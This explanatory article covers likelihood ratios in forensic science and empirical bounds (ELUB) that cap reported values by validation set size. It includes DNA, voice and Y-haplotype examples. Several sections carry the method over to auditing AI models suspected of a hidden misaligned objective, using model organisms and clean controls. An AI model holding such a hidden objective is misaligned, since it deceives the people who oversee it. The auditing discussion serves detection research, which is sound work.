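# Capping reported likelihood ratios by the size of the validation set

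## Likelihood ratios and the problem of too few test cases

A likelihood ratio (LR) measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. Forensic scientists use LRs to report on DNA, voice recordings, glass fragments and fingerprints, and computer programs now calculate many of them. A program can output an LR in the millions even if its builders tested it on only a few dozen cases. Some forensic statisticians have therefore proposed limits on the LR an expert may report, which loosen as the number of test cases grows.

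A similar difficulty arises when an expert must say how strongly a test result supports the claim that an AI model has a forbidden hidden objective. The expert can run the same test on models whose objectives researchers already know, but there are few of these, so a large likelihood ratio calculated from them may be mostly guesswork.

### Prior odds and posterior odds

Call the two competing hypotheses H1 and H2. In a voice comparison, H1 might be that the same person speaks on both recordings, and H2 that two different people do. The likelihood ratio is

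LR = (probability of the evidence if H1 is true) / (probability of the evidence if H2 is true).

A value above 1 supports H1, a value below 1 supports H2, and a value of exactly 1 leaves the question where it was. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives

posterior odds = prior odds × LR,

where the prior odds are the odds on H1 before this piece of evidence and the posterior odds are the odds after it. Take a juror who starts with prior odds of 1 to 100, or a probability of about 1%, that the suspect is the speaker. The expert reports an LR of 1,000. The posterior odds are 1,000 to 100, which is 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%. Had the expert reported an LR of one million, the posterior odds would have been 10,000 to 1, and a remaining doubt of one in eleven would have shrunk to about one in ten thousand. Any exaggeration in the LR passes into the posterior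 odds undiminished.

The LR has to be combined with the prior odds to give the probability that H1 is true. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000,000, the same LR of 1,000 raises the odds of H1 only to 1 to 1,000, so H1 is still very unlikely. Vergeer (2023), in *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems*, describes how this divides the work in court between the forensic expert, who supplies the LR, and the judge or jury, who supply the prior knowledge about the case. The expert is therefore responsible only for the LR, and a judge without statistical training will probably have to trust that its size is right.

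### From measurements to a likelihood ratio

Some likelihood ratios (LRs) are simple to calculate. Suppose a complete DNA profile from a stain matches a suspect's, and one unrelated person in a million would have the same profile. The probability of that profile is 1 if the suspect left the stain and one in a million if an unrelated person did, so the LR is one million. Voices and glass fragments have no such simple frequency to look up, so laboratories build LR systems. *From data to a validated score-based LR system* (Leegwater, Vergeer and colleagues, 2024) defines an LR system as an automated procedure with observations as input and an LR as output.

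Many LR systems work in two stages. A comparison program reduces all the measurements to a single number, the score, and a much simpler statistical model converts the score into an LR. Morrison and Poh explain in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence* why the comparison program cannot produce the LR by itself. A typical program for comparing voices fits a model with 1,024 components to measurements in about 28 dimensions, which requires estimates of 85,988 parameters. Laboratories seldom have enough recordings to estimate so many parameters well. The program's scores still rank comparisons usefully, since a higher score should mean more support for H1, but their absolute values have no meaning. *Performance Study of a Score-based Likelihood Ratio System for Forensic Fingermark Comparison*, by Leegwater, Meuwly and colleagues, examined a system that took its scores from the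 comparison algorithm of an automated fingerprint identification system. Vergeer points out that neural networks fit the same scheme, because they too end by reducing two sets of measurements to one number.

To convert scores into LRs, the developers need comparisons whose true answer they know. They run the program on pairs of recordings from the same speaker and on pairs from different speakers, then fit a curve to each set of scores. The LR for a new score is the height of the same-speaker (H1) curve at that score divided by the height of the different-speaker (H2) curve. These curves have only a few parameters, so a moderate number of known cases can be enough. Morrison and Poh require the known pairs to be separate from the data that trained the comparison program and to resemble the case at hand. For example, if the disputed recording is a lively mobile telephone call and the suspect's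 recording is a subdued police interview in an echoing room, each known pair should contain one recording of each kind, from speakers of the relevant population.

A validation case is a test case for which the true hypothesis, H1 or H2, is known. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *How to use this repository to make an LR system* contrasts validation data with case data, for which nobody knows which hypothesis is true. Below, n1 is the number of H1 validation cases and n2 is the number of H2 validation cases. Ideally, developers test the system on different cases from those they use to fit the curves, but when cases are scarce they may have to use the same ones for both.

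Validation cases show how often a system produces misleading LRs, which are LRs above 1 when H2 is true or below 1 when H1 is true. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (2024) notes that a misleading LR of 100 is worse than a misleading LR of 2. Even a sound system will produce some misleading LRs, because evidence sometimes does point the wrong way. The concern is strongly misleading LRs, and a small validation set is unlikely to contain any.

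### What ten cases per group can support

An example that Morrison and Poh use makes the trouble visible. Suppose that H2 scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean −1, that H1 scores follow a normal curve with mean +1, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. The height of a normal curve falls off with the square of the distance from its mean, so the natural logarithm of the LR at score x is

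ln LR = [(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / 2 = 2x,

and therefore LR = e^(2x). At a score of 0 the curves cross and the LR is 1. About 16% of H2 cases score above 0 and so produce a misleading LR, although every value the formula yields is correct.

Now suppose a new case scores 5. The formula gives e^10, or about 22,000. That score lies four standard deviations above the H1 mean and six above the H2 mean, so both curves are close to zero there. The LR is large only because the H2 curve is much lower than the H1 curve. If the laboratory has ten validation cases of each kind, the chance that at least one of its H1 cases scores 5 or more is about 1 in 3,200. For its H2 cases, the chance is about 1 in 100 million.

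The highest of ten H2 scores falls near 0.54 on average, where the LR is about 3, so the data end well before a score of 5. Beyond the highest score, the height of the H2 curve, which is the denominator of the ratio, usually comes from the assumed bell shape, with no H2 case nearby to check it. Large LRs generally arise this way. According to Morrison and Poh, they occur when the disputed item falls on the tail of at least one of the distributions, where there are so few sampled cases that small chance differences in sampling can change the estimated height a great deal.

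So far we have used the true means and standard deviation, but a real laboratory has to estimate them from its twenty cases. With two normal curves of equal variance, the logarithm of the LR is a linear function of the score, and its slope is the distance between the means divided by the variance. Here the true slope is 2/1 = 2. Suppose that by chance the sample means are −1.2 and +1.2 and the sample variance is 0.8, which are ordinary errors for samples of ten. The slope becomes 2.4/0.8 = 3. Equally ordinary errors in the other direction, with means of −0.8 and +0.8 and a variance of 1.2, reduce it to 1.33. The resulting LRs are as follows.

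| Score | True curves (slope 2) | Means too far apart, variance too small (slope 3) | Means too close, variance too large (slope 1.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55 | 403 | 14 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 3.3 million | 790 |

Near the middle, where the cases are, the three versions would lead a juror to much the same view, but at a score of 5 the highest LR is more than four thousand times the lowest. Morrison and Poh found the same pattern when they drew 1,000 random training sets of ten cases per group from these curves and fitted a line to each. The fitted lines spread further apart as the true LR moved away from 1, with some too high and others too low. In a criminal trial, an LR that is too high is usually the more serious mistake, since it tends to count against the defendant.

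More cases would make the estimated slope more stable, but they would do less to correct a wrong assumption about the shape of the curves. If one H2 case in a thousand behaves exactly like an H1 case, perhaps because the two speakers are identical twins or somebody mislabelled a file, the true H2 curve never falls below a thousandth of the height of the H1 curve, and no score can justify an LR above 1,000. At a score of 5, the correct value drops from 22,000 to about 960. Yet a laboratory with ten H2 cases has only a 1% chance of having such a case in its collection, and one with a hundred has only about a 10% chance, so the data will usually look normal.

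### Known cases for AI models

For AI models, the counterpart of a pair of recordings from the same speaker is the model organism, a model that researchers have trained to have a known misaligned behaviour so that they can test detection methods on it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes how researchers judge interpretability methods, which examine a model's inner workings, by whether they let a user recover the behaviour that was trained in. Existing collections include the 56 model organisms that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released in *AuditBench*.

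Here, H1 is the hypothesis that the model under investigation is misaligned in the specified way, and H2 is the hypothesis that it is not. The measurements might be the model's answers to probing questions or readings of its internal activity, and a program reduces them to a score as before. Each model organism is an H1 validation case. The H2 validation cases are clean controls, which are comparable AI models that the researchers know, or can reasonably assume, do not have the misaligned behaviour. With ten organisms and ten controls, an expert who fits two normal curves to the scores has the same problem as the voice laboratory. A striking result on the model under investigation can yield an LR of 22,000 or three million from just as few validation cases.

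The parallel is weaker for the controls than for the organisms. A speech laboratory knows that two recordings come from different people because it watched them speak, but researchers have no comparable observation to show that an AI model lacks a hidden objective. An obvious control is the base model, the version that existed before researchers trained in the behaviour. Wang and colleagues use it as their reference point for judging whether an organism still behaves like a normal model. It is reasonable to assume that the base model lacks a behaviour that took special training to install, but that is an inference about its history. Wang and colleagues also point out that such evaluations implicitly assume that the organisms represent deployed models well enough for the findings to carry over. A limit on the LR can directly address the small number of test cases, but not these other problems.

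### Limits that follow the data and ceilings fixed by convention

A cap is the highest or lowest LR that an expert may report, and the expert replaces any value beyond it with the cap. Forensic practice already has a well-known cap, but that kind of cap does not help with small validation sets.

In the United Kingdom, the Forensic Science Regulator's *The use of allele frequency databases to assign a likelihood ratio* (2026) recommends that experts report any DNA likelihood ratio (LR) above one billion as "in excess of one billion" or "at least one billion", without the calculated figure. The Regulator's *Allele Frequency Databases and Reporting Guidance* (2020) had already retained one billion as the maximum, but with the vaguer wording "in the order of", which the Regulator now discourages because the calculated value can be, and often is, many times larger. *Consideration of the probative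 value of single donor 15-plex STR profiles*, by Hopwood, Puch-Solis and colleagues, analysed UK population data to help laboratories agree on reporting rules. The Regulator cites it for the finding that a full match at 15 places in the genome gives an LR of at least about 10^12, a thousand times the maximum. Experts with a full match on the current standard test may therefore skip the calculation.

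The DNA figure comes from multiplication, since no laboratory has tested a trillion people. Fifteen factors of a little over 6 are enough to make 10^12, and a database of a few hundred people can estimate each factor tolerably well. The product is right only if the places in the genome vary independently, or nearly so, an assumption the Regulator discusses at length. A score from a voice comparison or an AI test does not split into factors like this, so the expert has to estimate its rarity as a whole.

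The one-billion limit does not depend on the size of the database, but the Forensic Science Regulator's 2026 guidance also describes a limit that does. Some genetic variants are so rare that nobody in the database carries them, and a frequency of zero would make the LR impossible to calculate. One accepted remedy is to assign a minimum frequency of 5/(2N), where N is the number of people in the database. The UK database for South Asian people holds 400 copies of each genetic location, two per person, so N is 200 and the minimum is 1.25%. The database for white people holds 2,550 copies, which lowers the minimum to about 0.2% and lets a rare variant raise the LR further.

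For the laboratory with ten cases per group, a ceiling of one billion would change nothing, because the LR of 22,000 and the 3.3 million that came from an unlucky sample are both far below it. That laboratory needs a cap that tightens when n1 and n2 are small. The empirical lower and upper bounds (ELUB), one of the methods that Morrison and Poh compare, are caps of this kind. The analyst calculates them from the LRs of the validation cases, and, other things being equal, they move further from 1 as more cases fall in the tails.

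## How the empirical lower and upper bounds are calculated

Extrapolation means reading a fitted curve beyond the last validation case. In *Numerical likelihood ratios output by LR systems are often based on extrapolation*, Vergeer, van Es, de Jongh and colleagues (2016) proposed the empirical lower and upper bounds (ELUB) as a rule for when to stop extrapolating. Morrison and Poh describe ELUB as a secondary procedure, which works on the LRs that another system has calculated. The arithmetic is the same however that system calculated them, so it works for voices, glass fragments and AI models.

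An LR matters because somebody will use it to make a decision. To calculate the bounds, the analyst looks for the point at which that person might do better to ignore the system.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose a detective must either arrest a suspect, which means acting on H1, or let him go, which means acting on H2. She can go wrong by arresting an innocent man (a false alarm) or by releasing a guilty one (a miss). If a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss, she keeps her expected costs lowest by arresting only when the posterior odds on H1 are above 4. Posterior odds are prior odds times the LR, so this amounts to a threshold on the LR, which we can call θ:

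θ = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) / prior odds.

With prior odds of 1 to 5, θ is 4/(1/5) = 20, so she needs an LR above 20 to make the arrest. The threshold can also be below 1. If the prior odds are 2 to 1 in favour of H1 and a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, θ is 0.2/2 = 0.1, so she will act on H1 unless the evidence favours H2 by a factor of ten or more.

The expert who reports the LR does not know θ, because the prior odds and the costs are for others to judge, so the analyst repeats the calculation for a range of thresholds. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), which describes software for evaluating speaker recognition, simplifies this by setting both costs to 1 and varying only the prior probability of H1. The thresholds that matter in practice can span a wide range. From 1997 to 2008, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set this prior at about 0.092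 in its speaker recognition evaluations, which corresponds to a θ of about 9.9. In 2010 it lowered the prior to 0.001, which raised θ to 999.

### Deciding with the system and without it

For validation cases the analyst knows the truth and can count the errors that each threshold would cause. The expected cost of deciding with the system, as *Deconstructing Cross-Entropy for Probabilistic Binary Classifiers* sets it out, is a sum of two products:

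(share of H1 cases missed) × P(H1) × (cost of a miss) + (share of H2 cases giving a false alarm) × P(H2) × (cost of a false alarm),

where P(H1) and P(H2) are the prior probabilities. Now divide everything by P(H1) × (cost of a miss). The factor left in front of the false alarms is P(H2) × (cost of a false alarm) divided by P(H1) × (cost of a miss), which is exactly θ. In these units, the expected cost is the share of misses plus θ times the share of false alarms.

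Next, take the system away. The detective is left with her prior odds, as if every LR were 1. When θ is above 1, an LR of 1 is never enough, so she never acts on H1. She raises no false alarms and misses every H1 case, at a cost of 1 in the same units. The normalised Bayes error rate is the expected cost with the system divided by the expected cost without it. For θ above 1, it is

rate = (share of H1 cases with LR below θ) + θ × (share of H2 cases with LR at or above θ).

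When θ is below 1, the detective without a system always acts on H1. She misses nobody and raises a false alarm in every H2 case, which costs θ. Dividing by θ gives the mirror formula:

rate = (1/θ) × (share of H1 cases with LR at or below θ) + (share of H2 cases with LR above θ).

A rate of 0 means that decisions made with the system contain no errors, and a rate of 1 means that the system is no better than nothing. Above 1, the detective would save money, or injustice, by switching it off. (Morrison and Poh turn the fraction upside down, so in their version the system helps when the value is above 1.)

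Suppose a laboratory has 100 H1 and 100 H2 validation cases, and a decision-maker's θ is 20. If 30 of the H1 cases have LRs below 20 and 2 of the H2 cases have LRs of 20 or more, the rate is 0.30 + 20 × 0.02 = 0.70, and the system reduces the loss from errors by 30%. With 4 such H2 cases, the rate is 0.30 + 20 × 0.04 = 1.10, and the system increases the loss by 10%. Two more false alarms have this large an effect because each one weighs as much as 20 misses at this threshold.

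The condition that the rate is below 1 can also take a form that is easier to remember. For θ above 1, a little algebra turns it into

θ < (share of H1 cases with LR at or above θ) / (share of H2 cases with LR at or above θ).

In other words, LRs of 20 or more must be over 20 times as common among H1 cases as among H2 cases. In the example, two false alarms give a ratio of 0.70/0.02 = 35, which passes, and four give 0.70/0.04 = 17.5, which fails.

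A sound system should always pass unless the choice of cases is unlucky. Vergeer uses the same benchmark, prior odds alone, to compare several classes of LR system, and argues that each improves on having no system. But he assumes that the systems are well calibrated, meaning that their distributions match the real world. A laboratory with ten cases per group cannot assume this in the tails, where its large LRs come from.

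### One imagined error

The rate as it stands does not restrain a system with few validation cases. Suppose a laboratory has ten H1 cases, with LRs between 100 and 3.3 million, and ten H2 cases, all with LRs below 0.01. At any θ between 1 and 100 there are no errors and the rate is 0. Above 100 some H1 cases become misses, but the rate stays below 1 as long as at least one H1 case reaches θ. By this measure, the laboratory could report LRs up to 3.3 million. The limit would depend only on the largest LR the system happened to produce, and that value is itself in doubt.

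Vergeer and colleagues address this by imagining one more validation case, with a misleading LR. For θ above 1, the analyst adds an H2 case with an LR of exactly θ, just large enough to cause a false alarm, and recalculates the rate. For θ below 1, she adds an H1 case with an LR of exactly θ, just small enough to cause a miss. Morrison and Poh call such a case, which changes what somebody does, a "consequential misleading likelihood ratio".

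The analyst then raises θ from 1 until the rate, with the imagined case included, reaches 1. That value of θ is the upper bound. Lowering θ from 1 in the same way gives the lower bound. The analyst adds a separate imagined case for each threshold and removes it before trying the next one.

The upper bound is the LR beyond which a single further error would leave decision-makers worse off than if they had no system. The validation set contains no such error, but its absence from a small set is weak evidence that such errors do not happen.

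A test of decisions sets the cap, which removes the system from the decisions in which one more error would make it harmful and leaves it in place for the others. Suppose the cap is 10. Someone whose θ is 4 acts exactly as before, since any LR that the expert reduces to 10 is still above 4. Someone whose θ is 50 will never see an LR large enough to act on and so, if this is the only evidence, decides as though the system did not exist.

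### The bounds under complete separation

Complete separation means that every H1 case scores higher than every H2 case. It is common when there are few cases or the test is good, and we can then write the bounds as simple formulas.

There are two versions of the calculation, because some implementations add an imagined error to both groups at every threshold. Morrison and Poh do this, so their version has one extra miss and one extra false alarm. Take a θ above 1 that all the real H1 cases exceed and none of the real H2 cases reaches. The only errors are then the imagined ones. The share of misses is 1/(n1+1), the share of false alarms is 1/(n2+1), and the condition is

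1/(n1+1) + θ/(n2+1) < 1.

Moving the first term across leaves n1/(n1+1) on the right, and multiplying by n2+1 gives the upper bound:

θ < (n2+1) × n1/(n1+1).

For θ below 1 the condition is

1/(θ × (n1+1)) + 1/(n2+1) < 1,

and the same steps give the lower bound:

θ > (n2+1) / (n2 × (n1+1)).

When both groups have n cases, the upper bound reduces to n and the lower bound to 1/n. Ten cases in each group support LRs from 1/10 to 10, and a hundred in each support LRs from 1/100 to 100.

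If the analyst adds the imagined error only to the group where it matters, the other term disappears. The upper bound is then n2+1, from θ/(n2+1) < 1, and the lower bound is 1/(n1+1), from 1/(θ × (n1+1)) < 1. The two versions differ little unless a group is tiny, as the following values show.

| H1 cases (n1) | H2 cases (n2) | Bounds with an error added to each group | Bounds with an error added to one group |
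|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1/10 to 10 | 1/11 to 11 |
| 10 | 100 | 1/10.9 to 91.8 | 1/11 to 101 |
| 100 | 10 | 1/91.8 to 10.9 | 1/101 to 11 |
| 100 | 100 | 1/100 to 100 | 1/101 to 101 |

The two middle rows matter most for anyone planning a validation study. The upper bound depends mainly on the number of H2 cases, and the lower bound mainly on the number of H1 cases. A laboratory with ten H2 cases that raises its H1 cases from ten to a thousand lifts its upper bound only from 10 to just under 11. In the upper formula, the H1 cases enter through the factor n1/(n1+1), which is 1/2 for a single case and approaches 1 as n1 grows, so they can never change the cap by more than a factor of two. A result that is a hundred times more probable under H1 than under H2 must be very rare under H2, and only H2 cases can show how rare it is. For AI models, the limit on how strongly an expert may say that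 a model is misaligned therefore depends mainly on the number of clean controls, however many model organisms the researchers have built.

*Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) analyses a simple model in which a suspect and a stain share a trait and the expert looks the trait up in a database of L people. If n of those people have it, the LR is (L+1)/(n+1), so it cannot exceed L+1. If the database takes the place of the H2 cases, this maximum is the same as the n2+1 in the one-group version.

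The formulas apply only if the system's own LRs lie outside the bounds. A system might separate the groups perfectly and still give every H1 case an LR of only 4. Its upper bound is then 4, whatever the number of cases, because every H1 case becomes a miss at any higher threshold.

### Ten cases per group

The laboratory in the earlier example has ten H1 cases with LRs of 100 or more and ten H2 cases with LRs below 0.01. With one imagined error added to each group, the rate at a threshold θ between 1 and 100 is 1/11 + θ/11. If one of the ten H2 cases instead has an LR of 50, there are two false alarms, one real and one imagined, for every θ up to 50, and the rate becomes 1/11 + 2θ/11.

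| Threshold θ | Rate with no real errors | Rate when one H2 case has an LR of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.91 |
| 20 | 1.91 | 3.73 |

The cap is 10 in the first situation and 5 in the second. A single real error halves it, and would also do so with a hundred cases per group, from 100 to 50. A second H2 case with a large LR would lower the laboratory's cap to 10/3, or about 3.3, and a third would lower it to 2.5.

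An error of the opposite kind affects the upper bound much less. If one of the ten H1 cases had an LR of 0.02 and none of the H2 cases had a misleading LR, the upper bound would fall from 10 to 9, while the lower bound would rise from 1/10 to 1/5.

The size of a misleading LR hardly matters once it exceeds the cap. An H2 case with an LR of 50 and one with an LR of five million both reduce the cap to 5, although the second is a far more worrying sign about the system. An H2 case with an LR of 3 has no effect, because a second false alarm is allowed at thresholds up to 3, and above 3 the case no longer causes one. A laboratory that monitors only its ELUB values could therefore miss a system that very often produces mildly misleading LRs, or one that has produced a single extremely misleading LR.

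In real validation sets, the two groups' scores usually overlap, which makes the caps tighter. In the earlier example with two normal curves, the correct LR at a score x is e^(2x). If the ten scores in each group fall exactly where ten such scores fall on average, the H1 cases have LRs from 0.34 to 161 and the H2 cases from 0.006 to 2.9. With an imagined error in each group, the rate stays below 1 until θ passes 5.8, when a fifth H1 case becomes a miss and pushes it above 1. The upper bound is therefore 5.8 and, by symmetry, the lower bound is 1/5.8.

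A new case with a score of 5, for which the formula gave an LR of about 22,000, now gets an LR of 5.8. A juror with prior odds of 1 to 100 would end with a probability of about 5% instead of more than 99%. In this example, the new LR greatly understates the evidence, since 22,000 was the correct value. But the laboratory has only twenty cases to go on, and it would have the same twenty if the true value were 790 or 960.

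Rare failures also affect the bound. If one H2 case in a thousand behaves exactly like an H1 case, the correct LR is limited to 1,000. A laboratory with 10,000 H2 cases would expect to find about ten of these, and adding the one imagined error would make its cap roughly 10,000/11, or a little over 900. A laboratory with ten H2 cases will almost certainly find none, but its cap of 10 is still far below 1,000. Intermediate sizes are more of a problem. With 2,000 H2 cases, there is about a 14% chance of finding none, and the cap could then be as high as 2,000, twice the correct limit. The imagined error gives some protection against failures that a small sample has missed, but it does not guarantee that the cap is below the correct LR.

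### Running the calculation on a computer

The Netherlands Forensic Institute includes ELUB in lir, its Python package for building and testing LR systems. According to *LIR Python Likelihood Ratio Toolkit*, the package dates from 2020 and was completely redesigned in 2025. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *lir.algorithms.bayeserror module* states that the ELUB function adds one misleading case to each group by default and works to an accuracy of 0.01 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 2.3% in the LR itself. The function replaces LRs of zero and infinity, which some systems produce when the two groups separate completely, with one-billionth and one billion. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *lir.bounding module* applies the bounds and also offers a cruder alternative that limits LRs to between 1/N and N for N sources.

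Descriptions of ELUB differ in ways that can change the answer for a small validation set, so a laboratory should check which one its software follows. The lir documentation includes a short MATLAB program that it attributes to the 2016 paper's authors. The program steps through thresholds from 10^−7 to 10^7 and adds an imagined case at each step, to the H1 group below 1 and to the H2 group from 1 upwards. As printed, it never removes the earlier imagined cases, so by θ = 1 the H1 group contains 700 imagined misses. For ten perfectly separated cases per group, the rate then never falls below 1 and the program finds no bounds, whereas the definition gives bounds of 1/11 and 11.

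Morrison and Poh's description has a different weakness. They test only thresholds equal to the LR of some case in the data. This is harmless when the LRs of the two groups overlap and lie close together. But if ten H2 cases all have LRs below 0.01 and ten H1 cases all have LRs above 100, they test no threshold in the gap between the groups, and every threshold they do test fails. Taken literally, their method then gives no bounds, although every θ between 1/10 and 10 would pass. Testing a fine grid of thresholds avoids the problem.

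If the rate rises above 1 and then falls back, the cap depends on which crossing the analyst uses. Suppose that the one troublesome H2 case among ten has an LR of 7 instead of 50. With an imagined error in each group, the rate reaches 1 at θ = 5 and stays above 1 until θ passes 7. The H2 case then stops causing a false alarm, and the rate drops below 1 again until θ reaches 10. An analyst who stops at the first failure gets a cap of 5. Morrison and Poh, like the MATLAB program, take the last threshold that passes, which on a fine grid is just under 10. The lower cap seems better, because under a cap of 10 a decision-maker whose θ is 6 would rely on the system where it fails the test.

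### Why one added error and not two

The number of imagined errors does not mathematically have to be one. Morrison and Poh say in a footnote that they assumed a single added case to simplify the method, and users of the lir function can choose another number. The choice has large consequences for a laboratory with small groups. If the groups are completely separated and each has *n* cases and *a* imagined errors, the same derivation gives an upper bound of *n*/*a*. With ten cases per group, the upper bound is an LR of 10 for one imagined error per group, 5 for two and 3.3 for three.

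Zero imagined errors is clearly too few, because the cap then rises to the largest LR that the system gave to any H1 case. One is the smallest number that ties the cap to the size of the validation set, and a probability argument also supports it. If the case under investigation is an H2 case drawn from the same population as the n2 H2 validation cases, then before anyone looks at the scores, each of these n2+1 cases is equally likely to have the highest one. The new case therefore has a 1/(n2+1) chance of scoring highest. Under H1 that probability is at most 1, so the fact that a new case scores higher than every H2 validation case can alone support an LR of at most n2+1, which is the cap that one imagined error produces. Two imagined errors would give (n2+2)/2, or about half of what this argument allows.

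The case for adding more than one error is that 1/(n2+1) is an average and may understate the false alarm rate in a particular laboratory. If a system gives a false alarm in one H2 case out of eleven, the rate implied by adding one error, a laboratory that tests it on ten H2 cases has a 39% chance of seeing no false alarms. A clean record is also compatible with somewhat higher rates, since its probability is still 16% if the true rate is two in twelve and 7% if it is three in thirteen. An analyst who wanted the usual 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is no higher than assumed would need to add about three errors, which would give a cap of three or four instead of ten.

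Adding one error is therefore fairly lenient by the usual standards of statistical testing, but forensic scientists have mostly worried that it is too strict. Morrison and Poh remark that one could already conclude that ELUB with a single added error is overly conservative. Many experts would consider a cap of 3 useless for a test that has never failed. How many errors to add probably depends on how much worse it is to overstate evidence than to understate it, which can't be determined by counting validation cases.

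In *A score based likelihood ratio framework for deepfake image identification*, Guo, Li and Tang (2026) compared bounds calculated with one to five added errors. In their LR system, H1 is that an image is a deepfake and H2 is that it is real. Increasing the number of added errors from one to five narrowed the range of LRs from about 1/231 to 98 down to about 1/224 to 81, and raised the share of images whose LRs fell outside the bounds from 36% to 46%. They chose one error partly because it gave the lowest log-likelihood-ratio cost, an average penalty for misleading or weak LRs, though the cost only rose from 0.0358 to 0.0361.

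These figures are of little use to a small laboratory. Guo and colleagues used 6,367 images from real videos for this step, enough for a cap above 6,000 if real and fake images had separated completely. The overlap between them had already lowered the cap below 100, even though Guo and colleagues let the error rate reach 1.1 instead of 1, and adding a few hypothetical errors to so many actual ones could hardly lower it further. With ten perfectly separated images of each kind, adding five hypothetical errors instead of one would cut the cap from 10 to 2.

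## Other limits based on counts and consistency checks

The ELUB caps depend on how many validation cases a laboratory has and on the LRs its system gave them. Some other limits use only the number of cases, and others use the LRs in a different way. For the same data, these limits can differ by a factor of thirty, partly because some are best estimates and others are set to hold even if the sample is unlucky.

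### Counting the sources

As a cruder alternative to ELUB, the lir package can limit LRs to between 1/N and N, where N is the number of distinct sources in the validation data. This takes little calculation, because a function in the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Source code for lir.bounding* just counts the sources. *LIR Python Likelihood Ratio Toolkit* describes a source as something that can generate measurements, such as a speaker or a pane of glass. Two hundred recordings of ten speakers therefore give N = 10, which limits LRs to between 1/10 and 10.

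The developers describe this range as "a logical consequence of having N sources", since no source can favour one hypothesis over the other by a factor of more than N. That is true if the analyst estimates every probability as a share of the N sources. The smallest nonzero share is then 1/N and the largest is 1, so the ratio of two nonzero shares cannot exceed N. But most LR systems fit curves or multiply factors together, and a larger LR can be justified if their assumptions are right, as with the DNA profiles whose LRs reach 10^12. The limit is therefore a precaution for analysts who don't trust such assumptions, and does not follow from the number of sources alone.

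Capping the LR at N, the total number of sources, is a flawed precaution because the upper limit should depend mainly on the number of H2 cases. If researchers test 99 model organisms and one clean control, N is 100 and an expert may report an LR of 100, even though only one control shows how rare the result is among models without the behaviour. Klomp (2024), in *Consistency Metrics for LR-Systems*, gives a better rule, which she says is usual in practice. The upper bound is the number of H2 cases, and the lower bound is 1 divided by the number of H1 cases. In this example the LR could range only from 1/99 to 1, so the expert could not report any support for misalignment. Klomp calls these limits the ELUB bounds, but ELUB gives values close to them only under complete separation.

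The other defect is that the system's mistakes do not affect the limit. Suppose there are ten H1 and ten H2 sources, and all of the H1 cases and five of the H2 cases have LRs above 15. The limit based on the source count would still be 20. ELUB, with one imagined error in each group, would lower it to about 1.7.

However, counting sources can be more cautious when the validation cases are pairs. Twenty speakers with two recordings each provide 20 same-speaker pairs. Taking one recording from each speaker also gives 190 different-speaker pairs. Entering all of these into the ELUB formula as separate cases gives a cap of about 182, while counting sources gives a cap of 20. The 190 pairs all come from the same twenty voices, so they hold less information than 190 pairs that share no speakers.

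### Counting rare DNA types

Forensic geneticists have dealt with a similar counting problem in the Y chromosome, which fathers pass to their sons. A laboratory counts the repeats of short DNA sequences at several places on the chromosome, and the combination of counts is the man's haplotype. *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (2026) explains that the haplotype is useful in sexual assault samples, where the victim's DNA often dominates an ordinary profile. But the haplotype passes down as one block, so the counts at different places are not independent and the analyst cannot multiply their frequencies. Mitochondrial DNA, which mothers pass to their children, has the same drawback.

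The older solution is to count whole haplotypes. Suppose that x of the N men in a database have the haplotype from the crime scene. The analyst adds the crime-scene haplotype to the database and estimates its frequency as

(x + 1) / (N + 1).

The LR is the inverse, (N+1)/(x+1). This is the Bayesian tutorial's formula for a shared trait, with the same maximum of N+1. If the database has 999 men and none match, the LR is 1,000.

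*A Nonparametric Bayesian Approach to the Rare Type Match Problem* describes this method as "too conservative for practical use". The counting rule may also give a lower maximum LR to a match on a newer kit, even though that match is stronger evidence. Newer kits examine more places on the chromosome and so distinguish more men, but, as *Considerations on expanding criminal offender DNA databases with Y-STR profiles* points out, the existing databases hold fewer men typed with them.

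### Brenner's argument for a larger value

In most databases, most haplotypes are singletons, meaning they appear only once. Brenner (2010) used this fact in *Fundamental Problem of Forensic Mathematics* to argue for a larger LR. Suppose the database has 1,000 entries after the analyst adds the crime-scene haplotype, and 900 are singletons. The counting rule gives each singleton a frequency of 1 in 1,000. If this were right for all 900, a new man would match one of them 90% of the time.

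The database suggests that this is far too high. If we remove each man in turn and treat him as a newcomer, 900 of the 1,000 have a haplotype that nobody else in the database has. So a new man probably has only about a 10% chance of matching anyone in it. If we divide this 10% evenly among the 1,000 entries, each gets a match probability of 1 in 10,000, and the LR is 10,000.

In general, as Brenner writes on his website, DNA-VIEW,

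LR = n / (1 − κ),

where n is the size of the database after the addition and κ (kappa) is the share of singletons in it. The LR exceeds the counting rule's value by a factor of 1/(1−κ), which is 2 when half the entries are singletons and 100 when 99% are.

The even division is the weak step, since a singleton may be more common than its equal share implies. In an artificial population with 1,000 equally common haplotypes, the correct LR for any match is 1,000. A database of 1,000 men from this population would contain about 368 singletons, so Brenner's formula would give 1,000/0.632, or about 1,580, while the counting rule would be right. According to *Impact of model choice on LR assessment* (2015), Brenner later described a population in which his approximation fails, but found that it holds in populations simulated with a standard genetic model. Brenner (2014) argues that for Y haplotypes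 an explicit model of how the population evolved matters much more than population frequencies.

*Impact of model choice on LR assessment* also offers an alternative that does not rely on the even division. It uses the number of singletons, s, and the number of doubletons, d, which are haplotypes that occur twice. Singletons indicate how often one new man has an unseen haplotype, roughly s/N. Doubletons indicate how often two new men share the same unseen haplotype, roughly 2d/N². If the suspect left the stain, the evidence involves one such man, and if he did not, it involves two who happen to match. The LR is therefore about

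(s/N) / (2d/N²) = N × s / (2d).

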